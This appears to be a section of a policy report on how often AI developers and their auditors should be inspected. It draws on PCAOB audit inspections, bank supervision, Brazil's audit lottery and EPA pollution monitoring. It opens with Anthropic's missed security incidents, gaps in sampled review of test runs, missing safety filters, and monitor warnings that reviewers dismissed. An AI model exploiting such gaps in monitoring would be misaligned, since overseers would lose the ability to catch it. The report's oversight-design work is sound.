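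Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, from January, that the company's first search missed. That search covered about 141,000 test runs but left out the batch in which the break-in occurred, so searching the same runs again would not have found it, however good the method. Anthropic discovered the break-in in August while assembling records for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

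Sampling would also have been a weak safeguard. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test records, after the tests finished. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random sample of one run in ten would have had about a 53% chance of missing all six (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53).

The delays in Anthropic's incidents, of roughly two, three and seven months, are all shorter than the formula's nine-month average for yearly audits. This comparison makes the company look better than it should because it leaves out failures that nobody has discovered yet. Yearly audits are still useful, though periodic audits are better suited to finding a safeguard that stays broken than a model that misbehaves for an hour. The biological weapons filters were missing from contractors' chats for about eleven months, so a yearly audit would very probably have taken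 place during that time. An auditor who tried a forbidden request through the contractors' tool would have found the gap.

### What loses little in a year

Brundage and colleagues point out that governance and safety culture change slowly enough for occasional examination. Suppose Northmoor changes its rule on who can approve a release once every five years on average, and its agents' permissions once every two months on average, both at random times. The table shows how much of the time an auditor's latest description would still be current.

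| | Yearly audits | Three-yearly audits |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on approving releases | 91 percent | 75 percent |
| Agents' permissions | 17 percent | 6 percent |

Auditing every year instead of every three years would keep the description of the approval rule reasonably up to date. It would do little for the description of the permissions, which would be out of date most of the time either way. This supports scheduling each item's review by how quickly that item changes, and it weakens the case for repeating a whole audit every few months just because models change quickly.

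However, a part of a company that changes slowly can also stay broken for a long time. If the person who approves releases begins to sign without reading, the habit is unlikely to correct itself, and it will take as long to detect as any other failure. Anthropic found a similar problem in its own training. Automated monitors had flagged some flawed practice tasks, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. More automated monitoring might only have given those reviewers more warnings to dismiss. An auditor who checked a sample of the dismissed warnings and asked the reviewers about them would have had a better chance of noticing the habit, even on a yearly visit.

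## Does inspecting auditors more often make their audits better?

In the calculations of detection delay, an auditor's chance of finding a failure is fixed. A regulator might raise that chance by inspecting auditors' work. In American accounting, the PCAOB inspects audit firms with many listed clients every year and the rest every three years. Two studies comparing these groups find better audits under yearly inspection. Other research suggests that some of the difference arises because auditors work harder when they expect an inspection.

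### How the PCAOB inspects audit firms

The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* requires the PCAOB to inspect every year any firm that regularly audits more than 100 "issuers", mostly companies with publicly traded shares or bonds. It must inspect other firms at least once every three years. The board can change these intervals by rule and can order a special inspection at any time. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Update 2024 Inspection Activities*, the firms it inspected yearly in 2024 included eight smaller ones as well as the largest firms.

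According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors choose some audits at random and others because an error seems more likely or would matter more. They usually pick recently completed audits, and the firm has no say in the choice. They read the audit team's working papers on selected topics and interview the team. If something seems deficient, they put it in writing and the firm can respond.

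The most serious findings, cases where the firm gave its audit opinion without enough evidence, go into Part I.A of a public report. Criticisms of the firm's quality control stay confidential if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

Even when inspectors visit an audit firm every year, they review only a small share of its audits. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) reports that they inspected about 50 of roughly 1,000 audits at each of the largest firms, so any one audit had about a 5 percent chance of selection. Inspectors also cannot question the client's managers or examine its financial records, so they see only what the auditor kept on file and what the client has published.

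In 2024, inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 52 percent of the audits they examined at the eight smaller firms on the yearly schedule, and in 61 percent at comparable firms on the three-year schedule. This gap shows very little about the effect of inspecting more often, because the firms on the yearly schedule are larger than those on the three-year schedule. Inspectors also look for risky audits, so neither figure is the rate for a typical audit.

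### How researchers measure the quality of an audit

Nobody can directly observe how good an audit was, so researchers use stand-ins.

| Stand-in | Why it might show audit quality | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual accruals | Large ones may mean the auditor let managers shift profit between periods | Honest reasons for large accruals, such as fast growth; fraud that leaves accruals normal |
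| Restatements, which are later corrections of published accounts | The auditor approved accounts that contained an error | Errors that nobody ever discovers; recent errors that have yet to surface |
| Profits that only just meet analysts' forecasts | Managers may have nudged the figures and the auditor let it pass | Companies that met the forecast honestly |
| Going-concern opinions, which warn that a client may soon fail | The auditor was willing to deliver bad news | Unnecessary warnings; anything about healthy clients |
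| Audit fees and hours | More money or time may mean more thorough work | Whether the auditor spent the time well; fees that rise because the client is risky |

Daniel Aobdia, an accounting researcher, tested some of these stand-ins against the PCAOB's findings. Inspectors found a serious deficiency in 27 percent of the audits. A restatement raised that probability by 11 percent, and profits just above zero raised it by 7 percent. He seems to mean percentage points, in which case an audit with a restatement had about a 38 percent chance of a finding. An unusually large accrual (one standard deviation above average) added only 2 points. The stand-ins therefore help predict what inspectors find, but accruals, which several inspection studies rely on, help the least of the three.

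### Yearly and three-yearly inspection compared

Tanyi and Litt (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*, compared the clients of small and midsize audit firms. They left out the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC), whose size and reputation could have distorted the result. They split the remaining firms at 100 listed clients and looked at two periods: 2000 to 2003, before inspections could have had much effect, and 2004 to 2011.

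In the first period, the two groups did not differ significantly in misstated accounts, profits that just met forecasts, going-concern opinions or fees. In the second, clients of the firms on the yearly schedule were significantly less likely to misstate their accounts or to just meet a forecast, and they paid significantly higher fees. Going-concern opinions were about equally common in both groups overall, but among clients in financial distress, the firms on the yearly schedule issued more.

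The earlier period makes this much better evidence than a simple comparison of large and small firms. If firms with more clients had always done better audits, the gap should have been there before 2004. The results also held when Tanyi and Litt used propensity score matching, which pairs clients with similar measured characteristics. But "significant" only means that chance would rarely produce such a gap. In a large sample, a significant gap may still be too small to justify three times as many inspections.

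After some firms went from being inspected every three years to every year, their clients' accounts improved and the firms' fees rose. Permanent differences between firms cannot explain this, because each firm is compared with its own past. But firms move to yearly inspections when they grow past 100 clients, and a growing firm may also be hiring specialists and buying better software, which could improve its audits even if inspections had no effect.

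Tanyi and Litt suggest that firms inspected yearly have more chances to learn from their mistakes and more to fear from the regulator. They also found that inspection reports disclosing deficiencies had a similar effect on clients' accounts under both schedules, which fits the first explanation. If each finding helps about equally under either schedule, a firm that receives findings three times as often should improve faster.

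Yearly inspection also made firms more likely to drop risky clients and take on safer ones. That would reduce misstatements among their clients even if their audits stayed the same. The risky companies still needed an auditor, and many probably found one that the PCAOB inspected less often. If so, some of the measured benefit came from moving risk to the firms inspected less often.

*Audit quality following the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's operation* also found that inspections had more positive effects when they were yearly. It used American data from nearly the same years (1999 to 2012), so it is only partly independent confirmation. It also included clients of the Big Four, which makes it harder to separate the effect of inspection frequency from that of auditor size. *The effect of PCAOB inspections on Big 4 audit quality* (Carcello, Hollingsworth and Mastrolia, 2011) found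 that unusual accruals fell after the first inspection of the Big Four and again after the second. This is a reason to think that inspections help, but all four firms were inspected yearly, so the study cannot show whether inspecting them every three years would have worked as well.

### Working harder when the inspectors are due

A firm inspected every three years can often predict which year the inspectors will come. The inspectors may look at any audit from the past three years, but they tend to choose recent ones. *The impact of the pcaob triennial inspection process* (Abbott and Buslepp, 2021) found that clients of these firms had significantly lower accruals in inspection years than in the years between, and attributed the difference to extra effort by the auditors. It also found some evidence that auditors learned to make this extra effort in inspection years after seeing how the first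 round worked.

Auditors may work harder in years when they expect an inspection, which could explain much of the advantage of yearly inspection. Suppose they put in 10 percent more effort in those years. A firm inspected yearly would work 10 percent harder every year, while a firm inspected every three years would average only 3.3 percent more effort. The first firm would look better even if neither had learned anything from an inspection. An inspector who visits every third year would also see the firm's best work and overestimate the quality of its work in the other two years.

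Large audit firms also inspect their own teams. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that teams can often predict these inspections too and put more effort into the audits that reviewers later select. The extra work makes a good rating more likely, and there is some evidence that it improves the client's accounts that year. The team's effort returns to its earlier level after a good rating, but after a bad one the team works harder on the same client in later years. That extra work improves the accounts only if the PCAOB has not judged the firm's internal inspection programme deficient, which suggests that more effort is not enough if reviewers direct it at the wrong things.

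Aobdia found a similar pattern when the PCAOB itself inspected individual audits. As a researcher there, he had access to confidential inspection data from 2003 to 2013 and records of hours at the eight largest firms. Kellogg Insight reports that after a serious finding, the audit team's hours on that client rose by 9 percent compared with audits that inspectors had not examined. Partners, the most senior people on the team, increased their hours by 20 percent. Two years later, the client had fewer restatements. Teams in the same office or under the same partner also worked longer hours on audits that nobody had inspected.

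When an audit passed inspection, its quality fell the next year and its hours fell the year after that. Firms that specialised in the client's industry were an exception, perhaps because their clients expect more than the minimum. Aobdia still thought inspections had a positive effect overall because, although 72 percent of inspected audits passed, inspectors examined only a small share of all audits. At a firm with 50 inspections among 1,000 audits, about 36 teams might relax after passing and 14 would work harder after failing, while improvements could spread to other teams in the same offices.

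### Do inspectors reward better audits or better paperwork?

Audit firms have long complained that many inspection findings concern missing documents or reasonable differences of judgment. This is plausible, because an auditor who asked all the right questions but wrote little down could fail an inspection, while one who missed a fraud but kept a well-organised file could pass. If firms know this, more frequent inspections might mostly lead them to produce more documentation.

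Aobdia's results are good but incomplete evidence that inspection findings improve audits and not only their documentation. Firms would be unlikely to add so many hours of partners' time just to tidy up documents, which junior staff can do more cheaply. The later fall in restatements is better evidence, because neater notes wouldn't reduce the corrections a client's accounts need. But clients may also have become more careful after learning of the finding, and the audits with findings may have been unusually bad ones that would have improved anyway.

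The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, notes in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of 312 audits in the 2025 inspections led to a restatement. A deficiency in an audit therefore rarely means a known error in the accounts. An auditor who gathered too little evidence might still have missed an error that nobody else has found, so the low number of restatements is a weak defence of the audits. Because deficiencies are so rarely tied to known errors, a lower deficiency rate also does not show that investors are getting more accurate accounts.

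### A model of inspections that depend on past results

Regulators can vary how closely they inspect as well as how often. Liu and Matsuno (2026), in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, model an auditor who chooses between high and low effort and faces closer scrutiny after a bad inspection. The chance of a reported deficiency is

r = q × π

where π is the chance that the audit is deficient and q is the chance that inspectors detect and report the deficiency. The auditor's effort affects π, and the regulator chooses q.

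In their example, the chance of a deficiency is 60 percent with low effort and 20 percent with high effort. High effort costs the auditor 0.5 units, and each reported deficiency costs 2 units. If inspectors always report 27 percent of deficiencies, high effort saves the auditor an average of 2 × 0.27 × (0.6 − 0.2) ≈ 0.22 units in penalties, which is less than the 0.5 units it costs. About 43 percent of auditors still choose high effort because costs vary randomly from one auditor to another.

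Now suppose the regulator reports 23 percent of deficiencies for auditors with a clean record and 90 percent for those whose last inspection went badly. Auditors with a clean record face lighter checks than under the constant policy, but they have a new reason to work hard, because a finding now would bring much closer scrutiny next time. Over two rounds, this policy uses about 3 percent less monitoring than the constant one and produces about 4 percent fewer reported deficiencies, while auditors put in slightly more effort.

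The gain is small, and Liu and Matsuno chose the numbers only to illustrate the mechanism. Their paper proposes a study that will estimate the real values from PCAOB data. In the example's second and last round, the model's formula implies that about 42 percent of auditors with a clean record choose high effort, compared with 55 percent of those with a bad one. This weakness resembles Aobdia's finding about audits that passed.

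The model does not directly compare yearly with three-yearly inspection. One round stands for a year at a large firm and for a three-year cycle at a small one, so an auditor in the model cannot relax for two years and then work hard in the third. The model does suggest that long intervals weaken the fear of closer scrutiny, because Liu and Matsuno value a consequence one round away at 95 percent of an immediate one. If that discount applies to a single year, a consequence three years away is worth about 86 percent, and the fear is about a tenth weaker than under yearly inspection. By this estimate, the interval matters much less than the difference between q for a clean record and q for a bad one.

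### Are the largest firms really getting better?

On August 13, 2026, the PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections of the six largest firms. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that the share of Big Four audits with serious deficiencies fell to 8 percent, from 20 percent a year earlier and 26 percent the year before that. The rate was 5 percent at both Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9 percent at PwC and 13 percent at KPMG. The other two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were still at 34 and 33 percent.

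In September, Ernst & Young described its result as its biggest improvement ever, according to *EY reports improved audit quality* (Cohn, 2026). The Center for Audit Quality also saw the figures as a sign of real progress.

George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts it. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that such a fall would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the rate would have been 17 percent, or 14 percent on a more generous calculation. He also notes that the regulator was under pressure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members. The SEC also cut the PCAOB's budget for the year by 9.4 percent, to $362.1 million (SEC, 2026).

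Kramer also suspects, based on the dates of the reports, that one or more firms may have had draft findings removed before publication. All four reports had the same date in 2025, but in 2026 those for Deloitte and KPMG were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and Ernst & Young's July 22. The law lets a firm contest draft findings with the board and then ask the SEC to review them, but the process is confidential and Kramer admits that he is speculating. He recommends that audit committees at client companies ask their auditors for the draft findings and compare them with the published ones.

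Liu and Matsuno's formula shows why the published rate cannot settle the question. Suppose that in 2024 a quarter of the audits were deficient and inspectors reported 80 percent of the deficiencies, giving a rate of 20 percent. The rate would fall to 8 percent if only a tenth of audits were deficient and inspectors were as strict as before, or if the audits were no better and inspectors reported only 32 percent of the deficiencies. Choosing easier audits to inspect could also lower the rate.

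Evidence from outside this dispute is mixed:

- The improvement began before the new board took office in February 2026. Ho (2025), in *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, quotes the acting chair as saying in September 2025 that early results already showed lower deficiency rates.
- PCAOB staff saw improvement at a broad range of firms in 2025, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*. This counts against favouritism towards four firms as the whole explanation, but inspectors could have become more lenient with everyone.
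- Canada's regulator, CPAB (2026), found significant problems in 34 percent of the audits it inspected in 2023, 24 percent in 2024 and 23 percent in 2025. Its figures also improved, but they barely changed in the year of the big American fall.
- Across the world, regulators found more problems at the six largest networks. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* gives a rise from 26 percent of inspected audits in 2022 to 35 percent in 2025.

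Some of the American improvement is probably real, since it began under the old board and fits a trend of several years. It is much less certain that serious deficiencies fell by more than half in one year. Restatements over the next few years may help show who is right, but only slowly and imprecisely, because they are rare even after a deficient audit.

### What the PCAOB may change

The PCAOB still inspects firms every year or every three years, but it is reconsidering what inspectors do on each visit. In June, its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, argued that a limited, non-statistical sample of audits does not give a complete view of how a firm works. According to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*, he wants inspectors to focus mainly on a firm's system of quality control, the procedures it uses to train staff, accept clients and check its own work.

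To prepare for this, a new standard, QC 1000, requires firms to evaluate their quality control every year and report to the PCAOB. It takes effect on December 15, 2026. According to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, the SEC approved amendments to it on November 2. George Botic, the only board member who had also voted for the original standard, objected to one of them. According to Accounting Today, that amendment removes an extra quality control function that the original required at firms with more than 100 listed clients.

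PCAOB staff have also circulated ideas for matching the size of an inspection to a firm's risk, but the board has not adopted them. In one illustration, for firms inspected every year, inspectors would examine 10 to 25 audits at a lower-risk firm and 25 to 60 at a higher-risk one, plus some chosen for particular reasons. For firms inspected every three years, the ranges would be 1 to 5 at a lower-risk firm and 1 to 10 at a higher-risk one. Inspectors could rely partly on a lower-risk firm's own tests of its quality control and rotate which parts they check.

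This is close to Liu and Matsuno's policy, because past inspection results are among the risk factors. A firm with a good record may relax just as inspections become less likely to catch deficient audits. If 5 percent of a firm's audits are seriously deficient, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one, but a sample of 10 has only a 40 percent chance. A lower-risk firm could easily keep its clean record for years while its audits got worse.

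### Lessons for overseeing AI auditors

These findings are most useful to whoever will inspect the auditors of AI developers, which under the FRONTIER Act would be the Commerce Department. Copying the PCAOB's schedule would be a mistake. Only about a dozen companies had published safety frameworks by mid-2025, so no AI audit firm could have close to 100 frontier clients. The PCAOB's rule would therefore put every AI audit firm on the three-year schedule, under which auditors have learned to save their best work for inspection years.

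Because there are so few audits, an AI regulator could also improve on accounting practice by examining part of every audit every year. Inspectors of a large accounting firm choose about one in twenty of its audits. With yearly inspection, auditors would have no uninspected years, and the regulator would notice if they dropped the riskiest developers to make their record look better. Fees would probably be higher, since Tanyi and Litt found that clients paid more when their auditors were inspected yearly, but frontier developers could afford them more easily than small listed companies can.

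Inspectors of AI audits would need more access than PCAOB inspectors have. An inspector who read only the working papers from Northmoor's interim review could criticise the reviewers for relying on an interview, but could not learn that the logs were missing. An inspector allowed to repeat a few checks on Northmoor's own systems could find out whether the reviewers had missed something important. Such checks would also make it harder for an audit firm to pass inspection with good paperwork alone.

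The regulator would struggle to tell whether inspections were improving audits, because AI has no equivalent of a financial restatement. It could create one by requiring a short inquiry after each serious failure is discovered, to establish when the failure began, which audits had taken place since then, and whether a competent auditor should have found it. A public count of the failures that auditors should have found would measure audit quality better than the inspectors' own deficiency rate, which falls when inspectors become more lenient.

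The accounting studies offer only an analogy for how often to audit AI developers. A developer might well relax between audits, as some auditors do between inspections. But an auditor who relaxes has usually decided to do less work. Northmoor's logging stayed off because an engineer forgot about it, so a better-timed threat of inspection would have done little to prevent that.

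## What do inspections in other fields show about frequency?

The studies of audit firms looked mainly at how well auditors worked. Other researchers have measured what the inspected party did when inspectors came more or less often, such as how many bad loans a bank made or how honestly a town bought its supplies. More scrutiny improved conduct in banking and public purchasing but made no detectable difference in Brazilian health clinics. In American air pollution control, publishing the monitoring schedule made the air slightly cleaner on the days when monitors were running.

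### Examining small banks more often

Examiners visit risky banks more often, so comparing American banks on the 12-month examination schedule with the small, sound ones on the 18-month schedule would be misleading. A bank with many bad loans may be examined often because of those loans.

In *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Rezende and Wu (2013) avoided this problem by comparing banks just above and just below the size limit for the 18-month schedule. A sound bank with $249 million in assets qualified for the longer interval, while an otherwise similar one with $251 million did not. Congress later raised the limit to $500 million, which helped them separate the effect of examinations from anything else that changes at a particular size. Between 1994 and 2012, the interval between examinations was about 98 days shorter for banks just above the limit than for banks just below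 it.

Shortening the interval between examinations by 100 days reduced the share of badly overdue loans by 0.64 percentage points, from an average of about 1 percent. Write-offs of bad loans fell by about a fifth, and return on equity rose by 1.68 percentage points from an average of about 12 percent. Some of the improvement in bad loans remained two years later. When Rezende and Wu ignored the size limit and compared banks only by how often examiners came, they found almost no effect.

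The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size. Examiners seem unlikely to prevent well over half of a typical bank's bad loans by coming three months sooner, and the estimates were larger still when Rezende and Wu looked only at banks close to the limit. Among national banks, which have a single regulator, the fall was 0.42 points. The comparison included only banks in good condition, so the study does not show how extra visits affect troubled ones.

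*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* finds that the top-ranked banks, which get more attention from supervisors, hold less risky loans and suffer less in downturns than similar banks, without growing more slowly or earning less. More attention is not the same as more frequent visits, however. The finding partly answers an objection that Emmons (2012) raised in a *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"*, which was that an earlier draft covered only small community banks and could not be generalised to large ones.

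### When the supervisors left

In 1983, the federal body that oversaw savings institutions in five southern states moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas at short notice. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving, and most of the rest were clerical staff or junior assistants. Two field supervisors remained to watch almost 500 institutions.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared federally chartered institutions in this district with those elsewhere under the same rules. By the end of 1985, the institutions in this district, which had almost no supervisors, had raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points more than the others. They also grew 15 to 21 percent faster. In early 1986, other districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of examinations, and the extra risk-taking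 stopped.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse led to about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. The cost is a rough estimate that multiplies the added risk of failure by the average cost of a failure. The evidence that the lapse increased risk-taking is much stronger. Ordinary commercial banks in the same area, which had a different supervisor, did not show the same pattern, so the local economy is unlikely to explain it. The oil price is also an unlikely explanation, because institutions in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), reached the same main conclusions.

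Oversight nearly disappeared in this episode, which is a much bigger change than moving from yearly to six-monthly reviews. The episode is also a warning about relying on compliance checks and company reports. Examiners mostly checked the books for technical compliance, while separate supervisors judged whether an institution was safe. The examiners kept coming, though about 28 percent less often and usually for part of a day instead of several days. By the institutions' own reports, their capital (the cushion that absorbs losses) improved slightly compared with that of institutions elsewhere. But when Kandrac and Schlusche excluded accounting devices such as deferred losses, they found that capital had fallen by about 1 percent of assets.

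Off-site monitoring between inspections can matter too. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* studies an unexpected cut in the Federal Reserve's off-site surveillance of some banks. After the cut, those banks manipulated their reported earnings more, and the ratio of their market value to the book value of their equity fell by 7 percent. They also seem to have spent more on internal audits to make up for the lost scrutiny. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik studied added scrutiny in Brazil, where the central bank uses software to help it supervise banks. When supervisors acted on the software's alerts, banks revealed inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported and lent less to weak borrowers. The extra scrutiny also hurt some of those borrowers.

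### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's federal audit agency used to choose municipalities for audit by public lottery. About ten auditors spent two weeks in each one, reviewing federal money spent over the previous two or three years. In 2009 the agency worked with two researchers to raise the risk of an audit in some places. It drew 120 municipalities at random and wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of them in a year's time. Their risk for that year was 25 percent, compared with about 5 percent in the rest of the country. If those rates were permanent, a municipality could expect an audit every four years instead of about every twenty.

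Litschig and Zamboni (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, report what the auditors found in three areas.

| Area | Problems at normal audit risk | Effect of higher audit risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public purchasing | Evidence of corruption in 32 percent of purchases | About 15 percentage points lower |
| Health clinics | 63 percent of households said the clinic was often shut when it should be open | None detected |
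| Cash payments to poor families | 14 percent of families received the wrong amount for their income | None detected |

The fall in corruption came almost entirely from purchases where officials had a say in who could bid, for example by inviting firms themselves. Corruption in open auctions was lower to begin with and did not change significantly.

The share of audited money involved in corrupt purchases also fell, from about 18 percent to 8 percent. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the number of purchases. Auditors usually did not record how much money was affected, so Litschig and Zamboni counted the whole sum under investigation whenever they saw evidence of corruption. Without that assumption, the difference was not statistically significant.

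The results for health are also uncertain. For one measure, whether health workers made their monthly home visits, the true effect could have been an improvement or a decline of as much as 21 percentage points. The experiment raised the risk of an audit for only one year, and officials may have hidden corruption better or moved it to money that federal auditors don't check. Litschig and Zamboni found no sign that spending shifted between sectors or years, but could not rule it out.

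Even so, the extra audits were probably worth their cost. Each one cost about $50,000, so the 24 needed to raise the risk cost about $1.2 million. If only a tenth of the money involved in corruption was lost, the audits saved about $6 million.

Litschig and Zamboni summarise other experiments, whose results are similarly mixed. In Indonesia, raising the chance of a government audit from 4 percent to 100 percent reduced the share of money missing from road projects by 8 percentage points. In Ghana, the threat of an audit did not change how health workers gave out mosquito nets, but most were already following the rules. In India, a charity began recording whether nurses came to work. Absences fell at first, but within eighteen months the scheme stopped working because its own administrators undermined it.

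### How long a finding stays useful

These experiments measure whether inspections change behaviour. An inspection also gives the regulator information, which goes out of date. *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations* (Hirtle and Lopez, 1999) measures how quickly this happens, using the 1-to-5 ratings that examiners gave American banks between 1989 and 1995.

One study compared two forecasts of a bank's next rating. The first used only the bank's financial reports and basic facts such as its region. The second also used the rating from the bank's last full examination. If the second forecast was more accurate, the old examination still contained useful information that the bank's reports did not. In 1990, for example, among banks whose last rating was no more than six quarters old, the first forecast was right for about 67 percent and the second for about 75 percent.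 Among banks with older ratings, both were right for only about 40 percent.

Over the whole period, the old rating stopped improving the forecast after 18 months to three years. For banks already in trouble, it stopped after nine to 18 months. Ratings also became outdated faster when the banking industry was under stress. Ratings more than three years old usually made the forecast worse.

These figures are upper limits on a sensible interval, because they mark when the last examination stops being useful. Hirtle and Lopez conclude that yearly examinations are reasonable. The figures may also overstate how long ratings stay accurate. An examiner who has read the previous report may be slow to disagree with it, and then two ratings will match even if the bank has changed.

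Lighter bank examinations did not fully make up for missing full ones. In the early and mid-1980s, American regulators cut their staff and often replaced full examinations with shorter ones that covered only some of a bank's activities. Hirtle and Lopez cite a later review by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The review concluded that the staff cuts had made it harder to catch problems in time to correct them. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring a full examination of most banks every year. The FDIC's conclusion is a judgment about its own history rather than an experimental result, but a staged audit regime makes almost exactly the same trade, replacing some full examinations with lighter ones.

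*Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) predicts 70 to 80 percent of bank ratings from public data alone. Ratings are closer to these predictions when examiners work off-site or are based more than 50 miles from the bank, which suggests that such examinations add less private information. Regulators may choose to examine simpler banks from a distance, which could explain part of the difference. But if an interim review of an AI developer consists of reading documents in another city, a regulator may learn little from it that it could not have worked out already.

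AI regulators could copy Hirtle and Lopez's test by repeating parts of an assessment after three, six and twelve months and recording which earlier findings still held. After two or three years, they would have evidence for setting audit intervals, which nobody has now.

### Cleaner air on the days that count

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measures fine particles in the air at more than 1,200 sites. Many sites measure only one day in six, on dates the agency publishes before the year begins. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used thirteen years of satellite images to examine air quality on the other five days.

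Particle pollution near these sites was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones, a small gap, about the same as that between a weekday and a weekend. The gap was over 7 percent in counties where recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when the same counties had recently had clean air. The six-day pattern did not appear near sites that measured every day, and it disappeared when a site closed.

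Local governments probably contributed to this. A county that breaks the limit faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal approval for road projects. Cities were 10 percent more likely to issue public air quality warnings, which ask people to take steps such as driving less, on monitored days. Zou cannot tell which factories cut back, and the satellite photographs each place only once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning. However, it is hard to think of another reason for the air to become cleaner every sixth day.

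Daily measurement would remove the incentive. EPA figures from 1993 put the yearly cost of a site at about $21,000 for measuring one day in six and $41,000 for measuring every day, so six times as many readings cost about twice as much. Mitchell Williams' *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring*, a law firm's summary of a report by the agency's inspector general, notes that some sites still measure only once every 12 days.

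Continuous monitoring fails in a different way if the inspected party controls the equipment. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou examined whether monitors stopped recording on days when local officials expected bad air. A monitor in Jersey City took a third fewer samples on those days. Across more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, they found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. Using independent operators does not fully solve the problem. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines Chinese cities that bought other services from the companies running their pollution monitors, and finds that air pollution dropped around the time the cities signed the contracts.

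### Why the results disagree

Three differences between these cases might explain why scrutiny worked in some and not in others.

| Case | Did penalties follow? | Could people predict the inspection? | Who chose the target? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small US banks | Yes, regulators could act against the bank or its staff | Mostly, with months of notice | A rule based on size and condition | Fewer bad loans |
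| Brazil, purchasing | Fines or prison, with good written evidence | They knew the month but not whether auditors would come | Lottery | Less corruption |
| Brazil, health clinics | At most the loss of a job, and absence was hard to prove | As above | Lottery | No change detected |
| Brazil, cash payments | At most the loss of the payment for families | As above | Lottery | No change detected, but little fraud to begin with |
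| US air pollution | Costly restrictions on the county | Completely | Published calendar | Cleaner air on monitored days |

Penalties explain the most. The Brazilian experiment is good evidence for this because the auditors, the towns and the increase in risk were the same in all three areas. Officials who buy goods must document every step, so an auditor can show a court that the firm that won a contract did not exist. But if villagers say a clinic was shut on Tuesday and the nurse says it was open, the auditor cannot prove who is right.

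Purchasing officials faced both heavier penalties and better evidence, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. Litschig and Zamboni's *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, another study of the Brazilian audits, offers one clue. A mayor's chance of prosecution and conviction rose with the number of corrupt acts that auditors found but not with cases of mismanagement, so more audits are unlikely to deter conduct that prosecutors ignore.

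Penalties also give people a reason to cheat. The gap between monitored and unmonitored days was widest in the counties closest to a penalty.

Predictable timing weakens inspections less than one might expect. Bank examiners usually schedule their visits months ahead, and more frequent visits still seem to help. In Puerto Rico, where towns know when they will be audited, those audited just before an election had about 67 percent less corruption in the short run than those audited just after. This difference had disappeared by the next audits.

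How quickly people can change their behaviour matters more, as does whether that behaviour leaves a record. A bank cannot replace its loans with safer ones in the week before an examination. A Brazilian mayor could not undo last year's purchases, which were recorded in files the auditors would read. But a factory can cut production on a monitored day and return to normal the next morning without the monitor recording it.

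The choice of targets explains less. Brazil's auditors chose targets by lottery and still reduced corruption, so inspectors can deter people without picking the worst offenders. Targeting should still help inspectors find more problems, because troubled banks change faster than healthy ones, which makes old reports on them less useful.

### When would extra reviews of an AI developer pay?

Extra reviews are most likely to change a developer's behaviour if a bad finding has consequences for the developer. This is only partly true at present. Illinois can seek penalties for breaches of its law, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act would not generally force a developer to carry out an assessor's recommendations. A third or fourth report each year would therefore add little pressure.

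Reviewers also need evidence that the company cannot easily dispute, which is easier to find in a compliance audit than in an adequacy assessment. If Northmoor promises in its framework to log what its internal agents do and the logs are missing, the breach is as clear as a fake bidder in a town's purchasing files. Experts could argue for months about whether its pathogen test is good enough, as with the question of the clinic. More frequent compliance reviews might therefore make developers keep their promises without improving those promises. The case for frequent adequacy assessments would have to rest mainly on what the company and the regulator learn from them.

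Extra reviews add more where outsiders cannot already see what is happening. Brazilian auditors found little fraud in cash payments to families, perhaps because neighbours know how many children a family has and could notice a false claim. Millions of people use a developer's public models and can report strange behaviour, but hardly anyone outside the company sees its internal agents. An extra week of a reviewer's time is therefore probably better spent on the internal agents than on the public models.

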